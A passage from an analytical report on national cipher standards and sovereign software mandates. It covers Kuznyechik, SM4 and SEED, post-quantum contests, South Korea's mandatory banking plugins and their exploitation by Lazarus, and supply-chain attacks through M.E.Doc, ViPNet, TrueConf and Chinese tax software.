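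Nobody has published a practical attack on either algorithm that uses the structure. *Multiset-Algebraic Cryptanalysis of Reduced Kuznyechik, Khazad, and secret SPNs* (Biryukov, Khovratovich and Perrin, 2017) attacks seven of Kuznyechik's nine rounds without using it. *Extended Differential Cryptanalysis of Kuznyechik* (Stănică, Dutta and Mandal, 2025) does use it, and recovers the full key from about 227,000 pairs of chosen messages, but only for a two-round version. The method's advantage over ordinary methods of the same type fell from 5.2 bits at two rounds to about 1.6 at four. *Integral Distinguishers and a 4-Round Key-Recovery Attack on Kuznyechik* (Kumar, Dutta and Mandal, 2026) attacks four rounds of a simplified variant. *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik* (2023) proves that one family of attacks based on the S-box cannot work.

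The evidence that the designers' story is wrong or incomplete is therefore very strong, but the evidence for a backdoor is weak. The doubt about the table's origin should bother the Russian government as well as foreign users, because if the program really is lost, Russia cannot check where the table came from. Perrin notes that somebody else could have compromised the process. Perrin also notes that NIST standardised both AES and Dual EC, the generator with the probable NSA backdoor, so an institution's name is a poor guide to the quality of its standards.

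### SM4 and SEED

China published its block cipher SM4 in 2006, originally for wireless networks. The specification gave the S-box without an explanation, as Russia's did, but within about a year researchers found that the S-box uses the same basic operation as the one in AES, which is well understood. The longest well-known attack on SM4 dates from 2017 and covers 24 of 32 rounds.

South Korea's information security agency developed SEED in 1998 and built its S-boxes from published formulas. The best-known attack, from 2011, covers 8 of 16 rounds and needs about 2¹²⁵ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

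| Cipher | Designed in | How the government chose it | Rounds | Rounds attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (128-bit key) | Belgium | Open contest | 10 | 7 |
| Skipjack | United States | Secret design, published five years later | 32 | 31 |
| Kuznyechik | Russia | Internal design, published without full reasons | 9 | 7 |
| SM4 | China | Internal design, published without full reasons | 32 | 24 |
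| SEED | South Korea | Internal design, published with formulas | 16 | 8 |

The table covers attacks on a single unknown key and leaves out the small saving over brute force against full AES. None of the attacks it counts is practical. The last column is not a reliable ranking of the ciphers' strength, because a low number can mean either that a cipher is strong or that few people have tried to break it. AES protects much of the world's traffic and is the most attractive target for researchers, so the seven rounds attacked in AES are better evidence of strength than the eight attacked in SEED. A national cipher with few foreign users will usually get less of this testing.

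### The cipher and the system around it

No public evidence suggests that a capable adversary could break Kuznyechik, SM4 or SEED directly. It would look for an easier way in, like the weak points in earlier cases: Turkey's reused key tapes, Juniper's random numbers and Clipper's checksum.

National ciphers can be harder to implement safely. Most modern processors have built-in AES instructions, which are fast and prevent a well-known leak in which the time software takes to look up an S-box in memory can reveal parts of the key. Fewer processors have such instructions for national ciphers, so users of those ciphers depend more on careful programmers. They may also have fewer products to choose from. *Analyzing CryptoPro CSP's Implementation of GOST Block Ciphers* (Danella, 2025) describes CryptoPro CSP as a widely used way to run Russia's ciphers on Windows and Linux. A mistake in a package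 like that could expose many organisations at once, however good the cipher is. In South Korea, banks delivered the national cipher, SEED, through software that their customers had to install.

### Post-quantum standards

Governments now face the same choice over encryption and signatures that can resist quantum computers. A large quantum computer would break the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign updates, and an adversary can record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. In 2024 NIST published its first replacements after another open international contest. The two main ones rely on the difficulty of finding particular short or nearby points in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some entries in the contest failed, including SIKE, which had survived years of review before a 2022 attack broke it in about an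 hour on one processor core.

South Korea ran a contest and received 16 designs in 2022. Researchers in several countries then attacked them. They recovered secret keys from the signatures of two entries, Peregrine and Enhanced pqsigRM, and broke some versions of a third, MQ-Sign. They also found weaknesses in a component of AIMer, which its designers repaired. In January 2025 the organisers chose NTRU+ and SMAUG-T for agreeing on keys, and HAETAE and AIMer for signatures. Three of the four rely on lattices, as NIST's main standards do, so a mathematical advance against lattices could weaken both the Korean and American choices. The contest showed that a national programme can get foreign researchers to attack its designs if it publishes them and invites attacks.

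In 2020, a domestic competition in China awarded prizes to several lattice designs, including LAC, which had also entered NIST's contest and been attacked there. In February 2025, China opened a worldwide call for new algorithms. Russia has worked through TC26. One of its candidates, Forsythia, relied on the same mathematics as SIKE and was broken when SIKE was. Another, Hypericum, builds signatures from Streebog, so a future attack on Streebog could affect it too. TC26 had not published a final post-quantum standard by mid-2025.

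*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) compares how much control 57 countries have over post-quantum cryptography, using public evidence to score each from 0 to 4 on several scales. It classes 20 countries as "makers" because they have a sustained national ability to design, implement or test post-quantum algorithms, and 15 of these both design and implement them.

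| Country | General cryptographic capacity | Post-quantum creation | Dependence on foreign supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Russia | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| China | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 2.8 | 0.3 | 4 |

Malaysia has spent a decade on national cryptography but adopted foreign post-quantum algorithms, so it scores well on capacity and poorly on creation. The scores are rough. A second person rated 20 of the countries and disagreed with the first about whether six of them were makers, though all six were near the threshold.

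Bouke states that the model measures control, not security, and that a well-examined foreign standard may deserve more trust than an unproven domestic one. Argentina, for example, has a domestic secure-communications system with a post-quantum scheme that no outsider has been able to examine, and it receives no credit as a maker in the model for that system.

Under the model, a country that adopts a foreign algorithm can keep substantial control if it can implement, test and replace the algorithm itself. That ability would matter most if somebody found a weakness in lattice-based cryptography. A country with its own experts could judge how serious the problem was and change its software without waiting for a foreign vendor. These experts would be just as useful to a country that used AES, and it could employ them without mandating a national cipher.

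## Interoperability: South Korea's banking cipher and the software it required

Nobody has broken SEED, South Korea's cipher, but most Koreans' browsers did not support it. Banks therefore put extra software on their customers' computers, and North Korean hackers later broke into South Korean organisations through that software.

### How the cipher led to plugins

In the 1990s US export restrictions limited browsers distributed abroad to 40-bit encryption keys, and later 56-bit. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. A foreign bank that relied on these browsers therefore had little protection against a determined criminal and none against the NSA. South Korea's government responded by funding SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key.

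Websites normally encrypt their traffic with TLS (originally called SSL), a protocol built into every browser. The browser and the website begin by agreeing on a cipher that both support. A 2005 internet specification allowed TLS to use the Korean cipher SEED, but Internet Explorer did not support SEED. Korean banks instead used their own unpublished protocols and supplied the code as browser plugins. They wrote the plugins for ActiveX, Microsoft's system for running Windows programs from web pages, which worked only in Internet Explorer.

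Electronic signatures increased the dependence on plugins. A 1999 law gave them the same legal force as handwritten ones if the signer used a certificate, a file that ties a person to a cryptographic key, from an authority designated by the state. In 2002 these certificates became compulsory for online banking and much online shopping. Customers kept them on their hard disks, which an ordinary web page cannot read, so the banks used ActiveX to access them too. The United States had relaxed its export rules in January 2000, which removed the main reason for SEED, but the certificates gave banks a separate reason to keep using plugins.

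*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2005 theft in which a hacker used a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, to get a customer's certificate password and take money from the account. After the theft, in 2006, the government also required firewalls and anti-keylogging software for internet banking. Korean companies made these products, so in practice the rule worked much like a sovereign technology mandate, although it specified only types of software.

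### Comparison with British and American banks

*On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) compared the Korean system with two British banks and one American bank. By then Internet Explorer had over 90% of the Korean browser market.

| | Korean banks | UK bank A | UK bank B | US bank C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Own protocols with SEED | TLS | TLS | TLS |
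| Login, besides a password | One-time code and a key stored as a file | One-time code | Key in a hardware device | One-time code |
| Signed transactions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anti-virus and firewall | Required | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Keystroke encryption | Required | Optional | None | None |

The Korean banks had the most security features, but Kim and colleagues concluded that these offered "at best a modest improvement". In a 2008 government survey of 849 people, only 1.8% kept their private key in a hardware device. The others kept it on a disk or USB stick, where malware could copy it. Its safety then depended on a password, and about 63% of people used the same or a similar password elsewhere. Two hackers in China had used keyloggers to steal 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 Korean accounts. The firewall ran only during a banking session, so malware could wait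 until the customer logged off to send out what it had collected.

Isolation was itself a drawback. Researchers had analysed TLS for years and its users usually got fixes quickly, whereas few outsiders could examine the Korean protocols. Korean customers also could not bank in browsers with newer defences, such as Google's Chrome, which runs each tab separately to limit the damage from malicious code.

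The researchers also surveyed 401 volunteers in January 2010. Eighty had used both Korean and foreign online banking, and 56 of them preferred the foreign service, mostly because it was simpler or more compatible with web standards. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean service, 14 said the main reason was that it felt more secure, a reason nobody gave for preferring a foreign bank.

The sample was not representative. A follow-up survey of 261 people that September found that those who could compare the two systems were younger and better educated than most customers. About half of them used another browser for everything except banking, and some restarted their computers from Linux into Windows to reach their accounts. More seriously, neither survey measured security. South Korea did not publish full figures on bank fraud, so the researchers could show that the system was unpopular and had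 technical weaknesses, but not that its customers lost more money than British or American ones.

### Programs that run all the time

In 2015 Microsoft left ActiveX out of its new browser, Edge. At about the same time, the South Korean government dropped the legal requirement to install the security programs or use the certificates, partly because foreigners could not get a certificate. Nearly all financial companies kept the requirement as their own policy, so their suppliers had to find another way to connect a web page to the customer's PC.

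This was difficult because a modern browser keeps each page in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which the page cannot read files or control other programs. The suppliers got around the sandbox as follows:

1. The customer installs an ordinary program, which starts whenever the PC starts and keeps running in the background.
2. The program acts as a small web server on the customer's own PC.
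3. When the customer opens the bank's page, a script on the page sends a request to that server, for example to read a certificate or to encrypt what the customer types.
4. If there is no reply, the page sends the customer to an installation page.

A malicious page can send the same requests, so each program has to check which website a request came from. Some programs did this check badly or not at all.

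According to the independent security researcher Wladimir Palant (2023), a typical Korean bank required five such programs before a customer could log in, plus a sixth to manage the others. Some of their makers used compilers about 15 years old and had turned off standard protections against memory errors. One product included an open-source library that was more than a decade and over 50 releases out of date.

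Palant blames a captive market, in which banks choose and pay for the programs and the customers who run them have no say. Palant also suspects that banks like the software because it helps them argue after a theft that they did everything right. This is an inference from the banks' incentives, but it would explain why they kept the programs once the law no longer required them.

### Four design faults

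Yun and colleagues examined seven of the programs that major banks required, in a study presented at the USENIX Security conference. They tested how the programs responded to web pages, reverse-engineered the code, and fed some of the programs malformed data until they crashed. They found 19 vulnerabilities and traced them to four design faults.

- **Too much power for web pages.** Anti-keylogging software intercepts each keystroke and passes it in encrypted form to the bank's page. In two products a malicious page could turn this on with encryption that it could undo, and so record what the user typed in other programs.
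- **Weaker TLS.** A browser accepts a website as genuine if a trusted authority has signed the site's certificate. All seven programs added their own maker to the PC's list of trusted authorities, so anybody with the maker's private key could impersonate any website. One maker had left its private key inside the product, and the researchers used it to sign a certificate for google.com that a test PC accepted. Most of the programs left the authority in place after the user had removed them.
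- **A way around the sandbox.** By combining two flaws in one program, a malicious page could install and run software on a visitor's PC.
- **Tracking.** Three programs could reveal the user's legal name to a web page, even in private browsing mode. Another collected hardware serial numbers, and outsiders could decrypt them with a test page that its maker had left open to the public.

The sandbox fault matters most against a capable adversary. Someone attacking a PC through its browser normally needs one flaw to take control of a page and another to escape the sandbox, and escapes are scarce. Yun and colleagues cite 2022 figures of 196 exploits against the part of the browser that displays pages and five that escaped the sandbox. The Korean programs run outside the sandbox, so a flaw in one of them can remove the need for both browser flaws.

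The count of 19 flaws is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers did not test comparable foreign products and a determined search finds flaws in most software. The design faults are better evidence, because they would exist even if the programmers had made no mistakes.

### Slow repairs

The study's summary lists all 19 vulnerabilities as patched, but according to its details, the makers only reduced the risk from many of those they could not fix immediately. They could not remove the keystroke feature that malicious pages could abuse, because banks' websites relied on it. They limited which sites could use the feature, but this would not stop an attacker who had taken over an approved site. One maker first responded to a report by blocking only the address that the researchers had used in their demonstration, so the flaw could still be exploited from other addresses. KAIST's *In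 South Korea, Mandatory Financial Security Software Becomes a Backdoor*, a summary from the university where several of the researchers work, describes many of the root causes as unresolved.

Even good fixes reached users slowly, because users got the programs from banks rather than from the makers. The researchers found nine institutions offering nine different versions of one product, released between February 2019 and August 2023. Even an old version of a browser can update itself, but Korean users often had to install each new version of the banking software by hand, and a bank might not offer that version until it had adapted its website.

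In a survey of 400 people whose ages and genders matched those of Korean internet users, 97% of the 378 who banked online had installed the software. About 59% of all respondents said they did not understand what it did, and only 15% knew that it ran all the time. The researchers also counted these programs on the PCs of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine; one PC had 24. Twenty-seven of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier. The average is not a national estimate, because 44 of the 48 were in their twenties and the researchers recruited the volunteers through their own institution and social networks.

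### North Korean attacks

Lazarus, a hacking group controlled by North Korea's main military intelligence agency, has repeatedly used this software in its attacks. The Slovak security company ESET (2020) found that the group was abusing VeraPort, a program that installs whatever other security programs a website requires. VeraPort's maker signs each site's list of programs, so an attacker cannot easily forge one. Lazarus instead broke into legitimate sites that used VeraPort and replaced the programs they offered with malware.

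VeraPort normally checked that a downloaded file had a valid signature, but not whose signature it was, so Lazarus signed its malware with certificates stolen from two companies, one of them the American branch of a South Korean security firm. The attack worked only on people who already had VeraPort and visited a compromised site with suitable settings, and ESET saw only two malware samples delivered this way. Sites could have made the attack much harder by using an existing option to compare each file with an expected fingerprint. SC Media's *Websites requiring security software downloads opened door to supply chain attack* reports ESET researcher Peter Kálnai's view that required downloads do add risk, but less than people might think if the supplier is trustworthy.

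In the next known campaign, South Korean police say, Lazarus broke into Initech, which makes the certificate program INISAFE CrossWeb EX, in April 2021 to look for flaws in the product. From June 2022 the group planted malicious code on the websites of South Korean news organisations. Readers who had a vulnerable version of the program received malware just by visiting. According to Daum News' *NK’s Lazarus Group hacked 61 S. Korean media, organizations* (2023), the attackers compromised 207 computers in 61 organisations, including defence and biomedical companies.

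According to police, the program was installed on more than 10 million computers. Yun and colleagues mistakenly describe all of these as compromised. Asia Economy reported in *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking* that the National Intelligence Service had warned that many people might not know they had the program, because it installed itself when they visited certain sites. About 80% of the computers had the fixed version by mid-April 2023, leaving roughly two million without it. Police reported no further data leaks or financial damage, and said they had stopped preparations for a much larger attack.

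A third campaign, which the Russian security company Kaspersky named Operation SyncHole, ran from November 2024 to February 2025. *Operation SyncHole*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes at least six victims in the software, IT, finance, semiconductor and telecom industries. Lazarus again used news websites, and this time a script selected certain visitors and sent them to a page run by the attackers. That page most likely exploited a flaw in Cross EX, a program that lets Korean security software work in different browsers. Kaspersky could not establish exactly how, but it found the same chain of events at every victim. The infected PCs had the latest version of Cross EX, so prompt updating would not have protected them.

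In at least one organisation, the attackers then spread to other computers through Innorix Agent, a Korean file-transfer program that some financial and administrative websites require. While studying the attack, Kaspersky found another flaw in Innorix Agent, which the maker patched before anyone was known to have exploited it.

Lazarus would have attacked South Korea without these programs. It also sent malicious emails to South Korean targets in 2020, and the known victims of the INISAFE campaign are a tiny share of the people who had the software. But the requirement put the same exposed software on PCs in government, defence and finance, which was unusually useful to Lazarus. Its victims did not have to open an attachment or type a password to be compromised. Yongdae Kim of KAIST said that attackers exploited the tools "not despite their security function, but because of it".

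### What the requirement protected against

South Korea had a good reason to reject 40-bit encryption in 1998, because a foreign government had deliberately limited its strength. SEED removed that limit. The damage came mostly from the software around the cipher and from keeping the cipher long after foreign browsers with strong encryption became available. The government could have required SEED for a few years and then let banks move to ordinary TLS.

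The anti-keylogging programs probably have some value too. Palant accepts that they may stop generic malware, although not malware written for Korean banks, and Kim and colleagues reached a similar view. Blocking generic malware would help against criminals who use the same tools in many countries, but a group like Lazarus studies its targets' software. The requirement may therefore have prevented some ordinary crime while making espionage easier. Nobody has measured how much fraud the programs prevented.

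In the 2025 study, 44% of respondents called the software somewhat or very helpful, although only 41% said they understood its functions. Slightly more than half would not have used it voluntarily.

Kim and colleagues recommended that regulators require banks to reimburse customers for fraud and leave the choice of defences to the banks. A bank that must cover fraud losses has a reason to drop software that does not work. British banks already had more of this freedom, and some recommended a security program called Rapport without requiring it.

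### The position in late 2026

In October 2026, National Assembly member Son Myung-soo presented figures showing that nine of 19 banks still required the software, according to a Korean news report, 임 (2026), *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로*. Yun and colleagues had earlier found that 11 of 17 major banks blocked customers who did not install it. The two counts cover different groups of banks, so the difference may not reflect a real decline.

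The hearing followed a series of suspected AI-assisted attacks on banks. The attacks affected about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank, 2,210 of KB Kookmin and 89 of Hana, according to Lee (2026), in *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*. Son told the hearing that at one of the breached banks, inspectors had found 22 vulnerabilities on seven servers connected with IPinside, a program that identifies customers' computers. Nobody has shown that the attackers used these vulnerabilities. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service promised to discuss improvements with other agencies but did not promise to end the requirement.

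The government has moved faster on other rules. Boan News, a Korean security publication, reported in 2024 that South Korea would allow AES from 2026. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the authorities announced in November 2026 that they would gradually replace a 2013 rule requiring financial firms to separate their internal networks from the outside, and that a task force is due to draft the plan by the end of March 2027. Later in November, the Financial Services Commission proposed that large firms check their systems for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once. These changes affect the firms' own networks but not the programs on customers' PCs.

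### China's wireless standard and Russia's web certificates

China tried to require a national standard for wireless networks and then accepted a weaker requirement. Researchers had broken WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption, by 2001. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use its own system, WAPI, from June 2004. WAPI relied on the cipher now called SM4, which was still secret, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a small group of approved Chinese companies to use it. The US government objected, and China suspended the rule in April 2004.

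In 2006, members of the international standards body ISO rejected WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, in favour of the one that became normal worldwide. From 2009, China approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone in China had no Wi-Fi, and a version supporting both standards followed in 2010. Because WAPI was added alongside the international standard, phones kept working on ordinary networks and users kept receiving fixes to that standard. This avoided most of South Korea's trouble, but it also meant that WAPI gave little extra protection to people who never used it.

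After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several foreign certificate authorities stopped issuing or renewing web certificates for sanctioned Russian organisations. Browsers warn visitors that a site without a valid certificate is unsafe. In response, Russia's digital ministry set up a national certificate authority, and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, started moving its websites to the new certificates that September. Chrome, Firefox and Safari do not trust the authority by default, so customers had to add it to their devices themselves or use a Russian browser such as Yandex Browser.

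The national certificates kept Russian sites running, but they carry the same risk as the authorities that Korean security programs added to PCs. Anyone who controls a trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website and use it to read any of that site's traffic they can intercept. Yandex said its browser would accept the national certificates only for a published list of sites, which greatly reduces this danger. A customer who adds the authority to the whole device does not get that protection.

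In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install such a certificate, and researchers found that the government was using it to intercept connections to sites including Facebook and Google. Google, Mozilla and Apple then blocked the certificate in their browsers, which protected Kazakh users from their government only because they used foreign browsers.

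## Attacks through required domestic software in Ukraine, Russia and China

South Korea's banking software gave North Korean hackers a way into many organisations at once. Opponents of sovereign technology mandates expect the same wherever every ministry is required to use the same local product.

### Concentration and captive markets

A skilled team may need months to find a usable flaw in an unfamiliar product, but the flaw then works against everyone who runs that product. A team that has time to study only one product can reach ten of 50 ministries if they are split evenly among five products, but all 50 if a mandate puts them on the same one. Dan Geer and six other security specialists made a similar argument in 2003 about Microsoft, whose software ran on most of the world's office computers.

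Variety helps less against an adversary with the resources to study every product. Suppose 50 ministries use either one product or five, split evenly, and the adversary has an independent 20% chance of finding a way into each product. On average it gets into ten ministries in both cases. With five products, it has a 67% chance of reaching at least ten ministries but only about a 0.03% chance of reaching all 50. With one product, it has a 20% chance of reaching all 50 and otherwise reaches none. A spy who can find the same document in any of several ministries would therefore prefer variety, while an adversary that wants to paralyse the whole government would prefer a single product. A single product also lets a government with few experts put them all to work on defending it.

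The argument that makers with captive customers have less reason to fix their mistakes should be weaker if several domestic makers compete, because customers can still leave a careless one. Mandates also bring in money that makers could spend on security. Sherman (2025) reports in *Russia’s Cyber Firms Are Getting Rich During War* that the Russian security companies Kaspersky, Positive Technologies and Security Code all had record revenue in 2024, and that Security Code earned much of its revenue from critical infrastructure.

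If concentration matters, capable adversaries should deliberately study required products. If captive markets matter, the makers should be slow or careless about repairs.

### M.E.Doc and NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began wiping computers across Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The malware arrived in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting and tax-reporting program made by a small family-run company in Kyiv.

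Attackers had broken into the company and put a backdoor in its updates. ESET found three tampered updates, from April, May and June 2017. The backdoor collected each customer's official registration number, so the attackers could tell which organisations they had reached. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

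Ukrainian law required businesses to file their VAT invoices electronically, but they could use M.E.Doc, several rival programs or free software from the tax service. Many early press reports wrongly described M.E.Doc as legally required, or as one of two approved programs. About 80% of Ukrainian companies used it, on roughly a million computers. The M.E.Doc case is therefore good evidence about market concentration, but it is not an example of a sovereign technology mandate.

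Being made in Ukraine did not protect M.E.Doc from Russian intelligence. Six weeks before the NotPetya attack, Ukraine had imposed sanctions on 1C, a Russian company whose accounting software was popular there. The sanctions reduced the risk from a hostile Russian supplier, but Russian intelligence had already broken into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc.

The White House later estimated NotPetya's total damage at more than $10 billion. One senior Ukrainian official thought a tenth of the country's computers had lost their data. The malware also spread through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The shipping company Maersk, which reportedly had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, lost up to $300 million. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in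 March. Much of the damage therefore also depended on a global product and on customers who had not updated it.

The captive-market argument fits the maker's conduct fairly well. Ukraine's cyber police said the company had ignored repeated warnings about its security, and its servers had reportedly not been updated since 2013. But many small software firms without captive customers are just as negligent.

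The document-exchange system that most Ukrainian public authorities use was attractive to attackers for the same reason. In 2021 Ukraine's security council, the NSDC, warned that hackers linked to Russia were trying to send malicious documents through it. This one system could deliver the files to nearly every ministry.

### Russia's deadlines

Russia has an actual mandate, but most of the organisations it covers have not fully complied. The mandate applies to "significant" facilities in critical information infrastructure, meaning important computer systems in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health.

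| When the government set or proposed the deadline | Deadline for Russian software |
|---|---|
| Before November 2020 | 1 January 2021, for preferential use |
| November 2020 (draft) | 1 January 2024, for preferential use |
| March 2022 | 1 January 2025 |
| November 2026 | 1 September 2028, with extensions to 2031 or 2036 |

The earliest dates come from Clifford Chance's *Postponement of transition of critical infrastructure to Russian software and hardware* (2020). Presidential Decree 166, which Russia issued a month after it invaded Ukraine, was much stricter. According to DLA Piper's *Sweeping New Rules for Foreign Software and Technology in Official Procurement* (2022), state-linked buyers immediately needed permission to buy foreign software for significant facilities, and from 2025 they could not use it there.

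Few organisations were ready in December 2024, when five of 25 companies at a ministry meeting said they had fully complied, according to www1.ru's *Russian State-Owned Companies Struggle to Comply with Presidential Decree* (2024). The article also cites estimates that only 15–20% of critical-infrastructure operators would finish on time. *How businesses are switching to domestic software*, in the Tatarstan business newspaper Realnoe Vremya, was more positive, reporting that most organisations legally required to switch were doing so, though it gave no figure.

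The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, then planned annual fines based on turnover to stop large companies from delaying by claiming that "there are no adequate Russian solutions", www1.ru (2025) reported. A year later the government moved the base deadline to 1 September 2028, according to Kommersant's *Правительство определило порядок перехода КИИ на российское ПО* (2026). An operator that signs a contract for a replacement by the start of 2028 can get until 2031 if the development project is complete by that March, or until 2036 if the project has started but isn't complete. Every facility in the lowest of the three importance categories gets until 2036 automatically. The Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews, in *Російська влада провалила імпортозаміщення софту для держслужб*, cites Russian media as saying that the 2036 deadline covers 92% of significant facilities. Ukrainian outlets have an interest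 in reporting Russian failures, but the automatic extension makes a high figure plausible.

Russian companies also continue to use foreign products outside the official exemptions. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that four American vendors accounted for 74% of backup software use among Russian companies. An earlier estimate, which a Russian backup company helped produce, gave domestic products about half the market. Sherman adds that many firms quietly run banned Western software because their systems would break without it. Since many Western vendors have left Russia, this software may no longer receive updates.

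The Russian record is hard to use as a test of the mandate because most critical systems still contain foreign software. Attacks on these systems reflect the security of both foreign and domestic products. The clearest evidence comes from a few Russian products that are already common in government.

### ViPNet and HelloNet

ViPNet is a Russian suite for building encrypted private networks, made by InfoTeCS. State bodies generally have to protect their networks with certified encryption products, which in practice are Russian. ViPNet is one of several certified products they can choose from.

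Kaspersky's *Russian organizations targeted by backdoor masquerading as secure networking software updates* (2025) describes a backdoor that the company found in April 2025 in large Russian organisations in government, finance and industry. The attackers packaged it like an update for ViPNet, a secure networking product, and ViPNet's own update service processed the package and started the malware. ViPNet's developer, InfoTeCS, confirmed the attacks and issued security updates.

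A second campaign, HelloNet, began by May 2026. Kaspersky (2026) found attempts to infect large organisations in government, energy, transport, education, logistics and industry. The attackers placed a malicious file in the ViPNet updater's folder on machines they had already reached, so the updater loaded their code whenever the machine started. They could then run commands, send traffic through the machine and delete ViPNet's logs. Kaspersky found no sign that anyone had broken into ViPNet's central update infrastructure, according to IT-Branschen's *Hackers misuse ViPNet software in attacks against Russian authorities*.

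Positive Technologies worked out how the malware moved from machine to machine. Its findings appear in Antipov (2026), *Вредоносный конверт, подмена DLL и прокси внутри svchost.exe*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. The steps were roughly as follows:

1. The attackers took control of a machine running ViPNet Administrator, which a customer uses to manage its own network.
2. From there they sent forged update files to other machines, including those in the linked networks of partner organisations.
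3. A flaw in how ViPNet handled these files let the attackers put malware where the updater would run it.

InfoTeCS confirmed the flaw and said an attack was possible only after the first step. Positive Technologies traced the activity from 1 June to 14 July 2026 and counted at least eight affected organisations. The HelloNet attackers therefore hijacked customers' own update channels, whereas in the M.E.Doc attack a break-in at the maker exposed every customer who installed an update.

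Kaspersky at first linked HelloNet to an unknown Chinese-speaking group, but with low confidence. The evidence was little more than a reference to a Chinese news site and a Chinese download server, which someone could have planted. In December 2026 Kaspersky connected one of the tools to a Chinese-speaking group named CoughingDown (Antoniuk, 2026, *Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus*). It still thinks several groups may have worked together.

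In at least one case, the attackers used that tool to try to steal documentation for specialised Russian software, though it isn't clear which product. This is direct evidence for the concentration argument, since documentation helps someone who wants to study a product.

ViPNet's repair record is mixed. InfoTeCS released fixed versions by mid-July, within about seven weeks of the first known activity. In the meantime, it advised customers to turn off the update service, which reduced the danger but stopped automatic updates. The bigger problem is that attackers abused the update mechanism in both 2025 and 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-4094 · Infotecs · Vipnet Client* (2024), a vulnerability database entry, had already described a flaw that let an attacker gain administrator rights with a crafted file in ViPNet's folder. The entry listed no fix, though it may be out of date. Nobody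 has shown that attackers used this flaw in 2026, but the same part of the product has needed repair several times.

### TrueConf

TrueConf is a Russian video-conferencing system that organisations can run on their own servers. No rule requires it by name, but restrictions on foreign software leave Russian institutions with fewer alternatives. Leonov, a Russian vulnerability specialist, cites a count of more than 7,000 server installations in Russia.

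A researcher at Positive Technologies found three serious flaws in TrueConf's server, and TrueConf released fixes on 27 August 2025. Attacks began around mid-September. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers were PhantomCore, a pro-Ukrainian group that worked out how to exploit the flaws without any public example to copy. Positive Technologies said the group "actively searches for vulnerabilities in domestic software" because this lets it get into many Russian companies. That statement is the best direct support for the concentration argument, although it is a security vendor's interpretation of the group's motives.

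PhantomCore, which Kaspersky calls Head Mare, returned in July 2026, exploiting two new flaws in TrueConf's server software. Every version since 2022 was vulnerable, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Head Mare APT Group exploits vulnerabilities in unpatched TrueConf server* (2026). The attackers took over servers and replaced the program that meeting participants download with an infected copy, so people from other organisations could be infected by joining a meeting on a partner's server. The Russian government told organisations to check every device that had joined an outside TrueConf meeting (safe-surf.ru, *ALRT 20260817.1*, 2026). Kaspersky (2026) reclassified the group from hacktivists to an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for skilled attackers who stay hidden for long periods.

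TrueConf's conduct is poor evidence for the captive-market argument, because it released the fix on 18 June, before the known attacks, and the affected customers had not installed it. The company's design was weaker, though, because until March 2026 the Windows program installed any update its server offered without checking that the update was genuine.

Attackers used that weakness outside Russia as well. Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026) describes a Southeast Asian country whose government ran one TrueConf server for dozens of agencies. Attackers, probably linked to China, put a malicious update on that server, which sent it to all the agencies. The country had bought a foreign product, so concentrating many agencies on one server did the same harm without a sovereign technology mandate.

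### China's required tax software

In China, the known victims of attacks through required software were foreign companies. In June 2020 the American security company Trustwave reported that a client, a British technology vendor, had opened offices in China and installed tax software that its Chinese bank required. The software worked as advertised, but two hours after installation it silently downloaded a second program, which Trustwave named GoldenSpy. GoldenSpy gave an outside server full control of the computer and remained installed even if the user removed the tax software.

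Days after the report, an uninstaller arrived through the same software, deleted GoldenSpy and then deleted itself. Trustwave also found older malware, GoldenHelper, in another version of the tax software from 2018 and 2019. The FBI warned American companies in July 2020 that the Chinese government had authorised only two providers, Aisino and Baiwang, to supply VAT software. A company that wanted to issue VAT invoices therefore had almost no way to avoid both.

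Nobody has publicly established who controlled GoldenSpy or whether the tax-software companies knew about it. Aisino has a state-owned parent, so a deliberate government operation is possible, but so is an intrusion by someone else. Either way, China's requirement gave whoever controlled the software a way into foreign businesses that would not otherwise have installed it. A mandate can increase the power of the country that imposes it while making foreign companies there less secure.

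### Attacks on Chinese office and VPN products

China is also moving its own institutions to domestic software. A 2022 order known as Document 79 requires state-owned companies in sectors such as finance and energy to replace foreign office software by 2027. Foreign intelligence services have targeted such domestic products, as the concentration argument predicts.

In 2020 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported that DarkHotel, a group that probably operates from the Korean peninsula, had exploited a zero-day in VPN servers made by Sangfor, a Chinese company. The group took over more than 200 servers, including 174 that belonged to government agencies in Beijing and Shanghai or to Chinese diplomatic missions. It then replaced a file that the VPN program downloaded to update itself. Sangfor issued a fix after the discovery.

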